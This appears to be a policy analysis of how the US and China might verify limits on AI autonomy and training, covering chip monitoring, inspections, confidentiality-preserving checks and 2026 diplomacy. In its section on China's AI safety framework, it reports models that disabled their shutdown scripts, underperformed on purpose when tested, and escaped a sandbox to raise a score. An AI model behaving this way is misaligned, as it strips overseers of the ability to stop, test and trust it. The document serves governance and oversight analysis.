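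Accuracy is a further problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* identifies no demonstration precise enough to give confidence that such checks would slow training substantially. One standard it proposes is to account for more than 95 per cent of a data centre's computation. Over 100 days, 10,000 chips provide a million chip-days. The 5 per cent left unaccounted for would be 50,000 chip-days, enough for a training run well above 10²⁴ operations. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ operations would therefore require much better accounting, many smaller sites, or both.

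Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data centre computation but could probably do so within five years if they made a serious effort. Their estimate assumes that training would spread across many sites and that militaries would use AI for secret work. The prototypes of 2026 are progress towards that goal but are still far from a system that Washington or Beijing could rely on to verify the other's compliance.

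### Monitoring inside the chip

Counters built into chips could also show whether a training run had exceeded a limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, and engineers could adapt these for the purpose. But Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. A secure version would need new hardware. Citing earlier research, Ansari expects this hardware to take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

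A chip can confirm its approximate location sooner. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years.

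These estimates don't account for whether the country using the chip trusts it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. China published no technical evidence of a backdoor and may have wanted to steer its companies towards Chinese chips. But the location checks American lawmakers were proposing would have required Chinese companies to run monitoring features designed in the United States.

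Chinese-made chips would reverse the problem, because American inspectors would have to trust a monitor built by a company under Chinese jurisdiction. Inspectors could not rule out tampering by examining the finished chip. Cankaya explains that tiny changes made during manufacturing can be nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

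Cankaya's design does not require a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own computers to check the other's, and both must trust only simple components, such as glass splitters, that inspectors can take apart. This is a good answer to the dispute over the H20, but people have to enter the building to inspect and guard the equipment, which brings back some of the exposure that technical monitoring was supposed to avoid.

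Monitoring also becomes more threatening if the same hardware can switch the chip off. Some designs would disable any chip that did not renew its licence at regular intervals. Ansari doubts that many states would let a foreign government hold such power over their computers. An agreement that used chips only for monitoring would be easier to accept, though a suspicious government might still fear that the manufacturer had secretly included an off switch.

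### Interviews and whole-lab inspection

People who work on an AI system may know things that no sensor records, such as whether a manager read a warning before approving a job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate layers of verification. Both have precedents and are simpler than the technical methods, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would still use interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce limits on AI research, where counting chips is of little use.

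A willing witness can reveal more than a supervised visit, as Vladimir Pasechnik's defection from the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. But an authoritarian government would see any effort to encourage such witnesses as encouraging disloyalty. Even an ordinary interview can help a foreign government learn which engineers know the most and which seem unhappy, and its intelligence services could use that to recruit them. American companies would have the same worry about their own engineers.

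Whole-lab inspection, proposed in AI Frontiers in August 2026, combines interviews with access to almost everything a company records. Inspectors could sort computing jobs by size and find out whether the largest were meant to improve AI capabilities. They could look up how long an agent had worked alone and who had authorised a training run. AI programs would search the records for suspicious passages, and people would follow up by questioning staff. Many companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so according to the proposal, setting this up would mostly mean giving inspectors permission to read existing records.

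Whole-lab inspection is the only one of these methods that directly covers most of what a rule on AI research would regulate. It requires no new technology, but rival states have never tried anything like it. It has been compared with the work of the inspectors who counted missiles and warheads at Soviet and American bases. Those inspectors worked under strict managed access, and at Votkinsk they had no right to read the factory's correspondence. The comparison shows that rivals can admit each other's inspectors, but not that they would let those inspectors read everything.

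The proposal also barely covers military AI projects outside the companies. Inspectors could count chips to look for hidden clusters, but finding that an army has 20,000 chips would not show whether its AI agents are doing research without approval. A government could accept complete inspection of its commercial laboratories and move forbidden work to a military base closed to inspectors. Extending the inspections to military bases would close this gap but make agreement much less likely.

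### Whether the secrets are already out

One objection to the whole-lab proposal is that it would give away trade secrets. The proposal's response is that the secrets already leak, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss discoveries on company messaging systems. Foreign governments can also bribe employees or break into networks. If a rival is going to learn the secrets anyway, letting its inspectors read them does little further harm and provides a check on what the company is doing.

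RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers some evidence against this. It concludes that existing technology is good enough to build data centres that would protect trained models from the most capable state attackers. But these centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. They could run a finished model for a government agency but would be a poor place for hundreds of researchers to develop a new one. The whole-lab paper may therefore be right about how hard it is to secure a research laboratory.

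The argument is weaker on what inspection would reveal beyond what spies already learn. A spy gets fragments, may misunderstand them and risks arrest. An inspector with legal access to the whole archive could find out which methods had failed, which the company trusted and what it planned next. Leaks may also be uneven, in which case mutual inspection would harm one side more than the other. The main example of a vulnerable insider is a Chinese national at an American laboratory, which does not show that American intelligence learns as much about Chinese laboratories.

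The argument also covers only one kind of exposure, the loss of technology. A foreign government might already know how a Chinese model works but not what the police use it for or which officials have complained about it. Even information a rival already has can be sensitive at home, as General Ogarkov's request during the SALT talks showed.

A confidentiality-preserving check addresses more of these fears. As Lawfare describes the basic idea, one side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other receives only the result and proof that the right code ran on the right data. Such checks have also drawn interest outside the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong discusses independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Dong also doubts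 that verification can take the politics out of the technology.

Even a check that gives only a narrow answer can reveal more than its designers intended. Daley notes that a series of simple compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley adds that nobody has shown they could do so for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

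A confidentiality-preserving check also works only for questions that a computer can answer. It might confirm that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations or that a named employee approved an agent's experiment, but not that the employee understood it. Whole-lab inspection is better suited to such judgements and could start sooner, which is a strong reason to consider it in an emergency. In ordinary times, both governments would probably prefer to wait for checks that reveal less. Such checks might be ready in a few years for a limit on training, but checking limits on research and military decisions may always require questioning people and reading records, even with better technology.

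### What each check exposes

Inspecting computers that are also used for other work could reveal unrelated secrets, a problem that missile inspections largely avoided. An inspector reading job records at a Chinese cloud company might come across facial recognition for the police or a list of subjects that a chatbot must avoid. At an American company, the records might include military contracts and users' private conversations. Neither government could easily exempt this work, because inspectors could not then check it for violations.

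Governments could reduce the problem by running sensitive work on separate machines, as the Soviet Union came to launch missiles and spacecraft from different sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The separate machines would still need some check, but inspectors could use a less revealing one, such as a limit on network traffic. They would then learn less about what the machines did.

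No one has measured how much each method would expose in practice, so the entries below are estimates based on how the methods work.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main kinds of exposure | Sight of surveillance, censorship or military work on shared machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Can begin now, though old chips are hard to trace | Weakness, through total computing power; targets, through locations | Almost none, though a count may reveal a secret site |
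| Physical inspection | Ready | Targets and weakness, through layout, power supply and idle equipment; some technology | Little, unless inspectors see labels, screens or restricted rooms |
| Limits on network traffic | Small prototype | Weakness, through how busy the machines are | Almost none |
| Network taps with recomputation | Prototype taps; pilot under construction | Little if the isolation works; technology and past violations if it fails | The checking computers see sampled work, but only a verdict should leave |
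| On-chip monitoring | Location checks are close; secure operation counts are years away | Targets, through location; technology, if the chip reports details of its work | Ranges from none to extensive, depending on what the chip reports |
| Staff interviews | Ready, but of uncertain reliability | Technology, past violations and loss of control of information at home | Possible whenever a witness has worked on such projects |
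| Whole-lab inspection | Needs no new technology, but rivals have never tried it | All five kinds, especially technology and loss of control of information at home | Extensive, unless such work is on separate systems |

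## Whether wanting control at home leads to accepting checks from abroad

Every way of checking a limit on AI autonomy exposes something, so a government needs a strong reason to accept one. Its own wish to control AI might provide that reason. The argument has five premises:

1. The government wants AI that it can control.
2. It fears uncontrolled AI in other countries, which its own laws cannot stop.
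3. It would rather share a limit with its rivals than restrain only its own developers or race without limits.
4. It will not trust a rival's promise without a check, and the rival will not trust its promise either.
5. At least one adequate check would cost it less than the danger.

If all five are true, the government should accept some check from abroad. China is the best test because it is the authoritarian state with the most advanced AI. But the United States would have to accept the same checks it asked of China, so American objections matter just as much.

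If each of the argument's five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 per cent. In practice the premises are linked, because a leader who became afraid of losing control of AI would find a shared limit more attractive and an intrusive check more tolerable. One frightening event could therefore make several of the premises more likely to be true.

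### What "controllable" means in Beijing

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). Chinese officials had been saying similar things for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In one from 2023, Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the UN, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and picked encouraging statements. Its list shows that the concern is not new, but it doesn't show how much weight China gives it relative to its other aims.

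Technical officials have been more specific. TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, prepared the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework, which appeared that September, warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may become unable to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that performed badly on purpose when they detected a test. It also mentions a model that broke out of an isolated test and into real systems to raise its score, which closely matches the OpenAI incident in July.

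The word "controllable" can refer to control by people, by the Communist Party, or by China rather than a foreign supplier. Xi did not mention the Party in Shanghai, which is unsurprising in a speech to a foreign audience. But TC260 counts producing illegal information as a safety failure. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot that gave an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could therefore count as unsafe.

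China already wanted control over its core information technology in 2015, when its national security law called for that technology to be "secure and controllable". Foreign companies worried that this meant replacing their products with Chinese ones. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, now lists backdoors in chips and other countries' export controls among the risks of AI.

So "controllable" means all three, but the concern about human control is more than a euphemism for censorship, because a model that disables its own shutdown script is as much of a problem for a Party official as for an American engineer.

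The three meanings of control have different consequences for inspection. A government that wants people to be able to stop an AI system has no reason to object to foreign inspectors confirming that people can stop it. If the government also uses AI to enforce the Party's rules, the records inspectors would read become more sensitive. And if it wants technology free of foreign influence, using a monitoring device designed in California is itself a loss of control.

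The main objection to the first premise is that the Chinese government wants other things more than control. TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". Xi urged countries to encourage open source, and Chinese companies publish some of the world's best open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that the developer cannot repair every copy. A government that put control above everything else would not encourage such releases.

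The framework is also not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said so on Chinese state television in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but added that regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a state research institute, says that in testing, companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review them and make spot checks.

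Li's description suggests that Chinese officials already accept that a company's word is not enough. However, they have accepted checks only by Chinese inspectors. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre run by the internet regulator, said in the same report that routine professional testing of safeguards was still lacking. Foreign inspectors arriving now might therefore expose weak supervision.

### Whether the danger comes from abroad

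Chinese law cannot restrain an AI agent that an American company runs in Virginia. If the agent escaped its operators' control, it could reach Chinese networks within seconds. TC260 considers a version of this danger, in which an agent with a legitimate task decides by itself to attack other systems and, in a severe case, causes widespread damage without warning. The committee also thinks conventional defences, which rely on fixed rules and known attacks, may fail against AI. China's own experts therefore doubt that the country could simply shut out foreign AI.

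*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by aisafetychina, summarises a May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy institute in Beijing. The essay warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argues that only China and the United States have the means to lead a response.

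But Chinese officials may fear American AI that Washington controls very well more than American AI that nobody controls. Xiao reports that China's national database of software flaws identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The obvious remedy for an AI that obeys a hostile government is a stronger Chinese AI, and a limit on autonomy would do little against such a threat.

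A government can have both fears, and Xiao explains how one could aggravate the other. If an American system malfunctioned and damaged a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might have very little time to work out whether it was an accident or an attack. This is a good reason to want quick warnings from Washington, but a weaker reason to want a limit on what AI systems may do, because a warning would often be enough to prevent a mistaken retaliation.

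American officials have mostly talked about a different danger, that of powerful models reaching non-state actors such as terrorists. According to aisafetychina, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in May that the planned talks would aim to prevent this. Xiao considers it the most promising area for early cooperation. Stopping criminals from stealing or misusing a model requires good security and shared intelligence, and the two governments could cooperate on both without limiting their own use of AI agents.

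The second premise therefore has support among Chinese experts, but less in the government's requests. Xiao observes that Beijing has not publicly stated a clear agenda for the dialogue. If the government were seriously alarmed that American laboratories might lose control of their systems, it would probably have demanded something specific from them by now.

### A shared limit or a freeze on second place

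Almost any government would prefer a shared limit to restraining its own companies alone. For the argument to hold, the government must also prefer a shared limit to an unrestricted race. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies gave Beijing a chance to say whether it had that preference.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run xAI and OpenAI, said they agreed. Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the same essay described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

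Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes these remarks and presents them as a response to the calls for a slowdown. TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI on the same day as Guo's remarks.

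The two statements are compatible. Guo did not say that China would never slow down, and the essay he was asked about combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind. To Beijing, that looks like an offer to stay behind permanently. Even before the essay appeared, according to Asia Times (2026), many Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten its controls on China anyway. In Shanghai, Xi had urged countries to oppose putting one country's security above that of others.

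A country's position in the race affects how much it would gain from racing or from an agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at 2 and a disaster that people cannot control at −50, and that the country behind has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Without any risk of disaster, racing would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 to the country behind and 6.8 to the country ahead. A freeze that removed all risk of disaster would be worth 4 to the country behind and 6 to the country ahead, because it would keep the leader ahead. A common ceiling that both could reach would be worth 5 to each.

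The table gives the smallest risk of disaster at which each country would prefer the limit to racing.

| | Country behind | Country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Freeze at present levels** | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| **Common ceiling that both may reach** | 0.4% | 3.2% |

The percentages depend on the invented values, but they illustrate a real difficulty. The country that is behind must be more afraid than the country that is ahead before it will accept a freeze. A limit that lets it catch up is easier for it to accept but harder for the country that is ahead. Negotiators already have this problem with ceilings on nuclear weapons.

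China and the United States may find it easier to agree on a limit on AI autonomy than on a freeze on training. If both countries required human approval for research done by AI, Chinese companies could still catch up, though more slowly than with fully automated research. The country whose laboratories relied more on AI agents would give up more, and at present that is probably the United States. This is one reason American companies might resist the rule even if they supported a general slowdown.

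American leaders have not said that they prefer a shared limit to a race either. The day before Guo spoke, President Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". At the November summit in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated that AI should remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). On AI, the authoritarian leader has been more willing than the democratic one to endorse international rules, although Xi gives up very little by endorsing rules in general.

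Some American reluctance comes from doubt about China. In a May 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance wondered whether China would also stop if the United States paused. Inspectors might be able to ease this doubt by showing that China had stopped. They could not resolve Trump's objection, because a leader who expects to win a valuable race has a reason to reject a limit even if the other side would certainly comply.

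Export controls on chips make a shared limit harder for both governments to accept. They are meant to preserve the American lead, and the larger that lead is, the more a freeze would disadvantage China. Relaxing them would make a freeze fairer to China but would reduce the lead that might persuade Washington to accept one. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they were ordering few while China built its own chips. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying he thought Chinese chipmakers were "many years behind".

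The third premise is currently the weakest of the five. Both governments have endorsed human control in some form, but neither has publicly offered to give up any AI capability it wants if the other does the same.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024, which led to Xi and Biden's statement on nuclear weapons that November. The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to aisafetychina, the Chinese announcement did not specify what the dialogue would cover. Before the visit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off".

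Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. On 20 September he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described the proposal as a means of communication, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks would not include export controls on chips, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

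Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, six months after agreeing to hold one. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report comparing their statements, calls the Chinese text one page long and light on details. The Chinese text describes a mechanism for discussing incidents, risks and benefits, but no inspections, data exchanges or technical checks. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". That could cause confusion in a treaty, because researchers normally use the word for AI far more capable than people, not for current systems.

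The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI, but he described it in two ways. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then picked the targets without asking anyone, that would break the first version of the rule but not the second. Without an official explanation, inspectors would not know which version to check.

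Chinese experts had expected this problem. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued in May that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. According to aisafetychina's summary, he recommended that the two countries agree on "red lines" and then work out detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks. The November understanding sets a red line but does not say how to assess or control the risks.

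As officials and journalists have described them, none of the three arrangements gives either country a way to check the other's conduct. This seems to count against the fourth premise. Both governments have accepted promises without verification, which suits China's general preference for declaring its intentions.

However, these promises have required the governments to give up very little so far. Neither government has said that it wants a program to start a war by itself, and reporting an accident does not slow anybody's research. A government could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on automated AI research, so a promise alone to observe such a limit would be worth much less.

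A more serious difficulty is that if fear of losing control leads a government to accept checks, the same fear also seems to make those checks less necessary. A government that really believed self-improving AI would escape its control would not want to build it even in secret, so its promise would need little checking. If the government thought the danger was small, it would have a reason to cheat but little reason to accept an intrusive check.

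These claims can all be true if governments are uncertain. A government might think that automated research carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster and a large chance of victory. It would then welcome a limit that its rival observed, but be tempted to break it if the rival could not find out. Neither government can see what the other believes, so even if both were frightened enough to keep their promises, each might suspect that the other was not. A check would then be useful mainly for showing each side that the other was as cautious as it claimed.

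### Three packages of checks

The fifth premise requires a check that is adequate and tolerable. Governments could combine the available methods in many ways, but three packages cover most of the range. The first consists of declarations and incident notices. The second uses confidentiality-preserving checks to test whether declared computing work followed the rules. The third is whole-lab inspection.

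| Package | What it could establish | Likely Chinese objections | Likely American objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and incident notices | What each government knows and chooses to report | Few, if both sides report equally | Few, though officials may doubt Chinese reports |
| Confidentiality-preserving checks | Whether declared machines broke a technical rule | Foreign hardware, and rules that Washington defines | Leaks from companies, and hidden Chinese data centres |
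| Whole-lab inspection | How people and AI agents in a company actually work | Access to censorship, police and Party records | Access to trade secrets, military contracts and users' data |

A fearful government could accept the first package most easily, and Beijing and Washington have already agreed to part of it. It also fits what Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks China would accept. Cai lists mutual reporting of safety incidents, exchanges of testing methods and early warning. But Cai says China would not agree to be "folded passively into" review systems that the United States alone had defined. Chinese scholars' views are not official policy, though they often indicate what the government will let people discuss.

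Incident notices are an inadequate check on autonomy because a government can report only what it has noticed. When OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June 2026 and let their test continue, even an honest American government would have had nothing to report to China. A dishonest government could avoid reporting an event by deciding that it was not serious enough to affect national security.

Notices could still be useful as a first step. If a government reported an accident that its rival had already discovered, the rival would learn something about that government's honesty. A long record of such reports might make later promises more believable. Xiao similarly argues for starting with emergency contact points, which the two governments could later develop into a more formal system.

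A real limit on AI is most plausible if it relies on confidentiality-preserving checks, because Beijing could prove one fact about a data centre without opening its files on censorship or policing. But the technology is not ready, and it suits a limit on training much better than a rule about research or military decisions. After the dispute over the H20 chip, China would probably also insist on helping to build and examine the equipment used for the checks.

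Whole-lab inspection would provide the best evidence about automated research, but Beijing is very unlikely to accept it in normal conditions. It would let inspectors read a company's censorship instructions, which are politically as well as commercially sensitive. Inspectors who could read any message and question any employee would be more like the investigators China obstructed during the COVID-19 inquiry than the chemical inspectors it admits.

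Washington would probably refuse too. Its officials consider the most advanced chips too sensitive to sell to Chinese companies, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. They would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read the code and research plans that produced that lead. American companies could also challenge inspections in court, just as the owners of chemical plants can insist on a search warrant. The United States might try to avoid this by making access a condition of a licence or a government contract, but a company could challenge that as well.

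A government's choice among the packages depends on how much danger each would remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster would do a government 1,000 units of harm. Declarations reduce the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, confidentiality-preserving checks by 1 point, and whole-lab inspection by 1.5 points, so they prevent 1, 10 and 15 units of expected harm. If the exposure they bring does 0.5, 4 and 20 units of harm, the government gains 0.5 from declarations and 6 from confidentiality-preserving checks, but loses 5 from whole-lab inspection.

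Suppose the government decides the danger is twice as great, so each package removes twice as much of it. Whole-lab inspection becomes worth accepting, with a gain of 10, but confidentiality-preserving checks are better, with a gain of 16. On these figures, a government would choose whole-lab inspection only if it became this worried before the technology for confidentiality-preserving checks was ready. That could happen, because AI abilities are improving quickly and a working system of network taps and recomputation may be years away.

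### What would change the calculation

A serious AI accident abroad would probably do the most to make China accept checks. If an American AI system escaped control and damaged Chinese hospitals or banks, Chinese leaders would have a concrete reason to demand access to American laboratories, and they would have to offer something similar in return. They might also cut connections with foreign networks and build stronger AI for defence. Their response would depend partly on whether they believed the damage was accidental, so the new incident channel could matter more than its modest terms suggest.

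An accident in China might instead make officials more resistant to inspection. They would know the danger was real, but an inspection would now reveal who had ignored the warnings. As with COVID-19, they might withhold records that could show who was to blame. An agreement made before any accident could reduce this problem by stating that inspectors would report only whether a company had followed the rules and would not investigate which officials were at fault.

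Access to chips is the most obvious reward the United States could offer. Washington might allow the sale of better chips to Chinese data centres that accepted monitoring, and inspectors would then know where to look. However, American officials excluded chips from the September talks, and many of them would see such sales as helping a rival catch up. China might also refuse chips with foreign monitors inside them, so the monitoring equipment would probably have to be outside the chips.

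Who did the inspecting would also matter. Xi wants the UN to have an important role and has promoted the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Given its record with chemical inspectors, China might find an international AI inspectorate easier to admit than a team of Americans. But Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and Xiao notes that some in Washington see the Shanghai organisation as a rival to an American-led one. The present American government is therefore likely to reject the kind of inspector that China would find easiest to accept.

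The two countries could avoid part of this dispute by building on checks they already carry out at home. International nuclear inspectors usually start with each government's own accounts of its nuclear material and then test whether those accounts are accurate. If Chinese regulators made the spot checks Li described, they would produce records of which AI agents had permission to do research and who had approved it. A joint team could test a random sample of those records without reading everything else in the company. American regulators would have to keep comparable records.

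The host government could tolerate this arrangement because its officials would see the evidence first, but that would also let them falsify the records or leave out a secret laboratory. Inspectors would still need to count chips and look for undeclared data centres, but the government could keep most of its political secrets.
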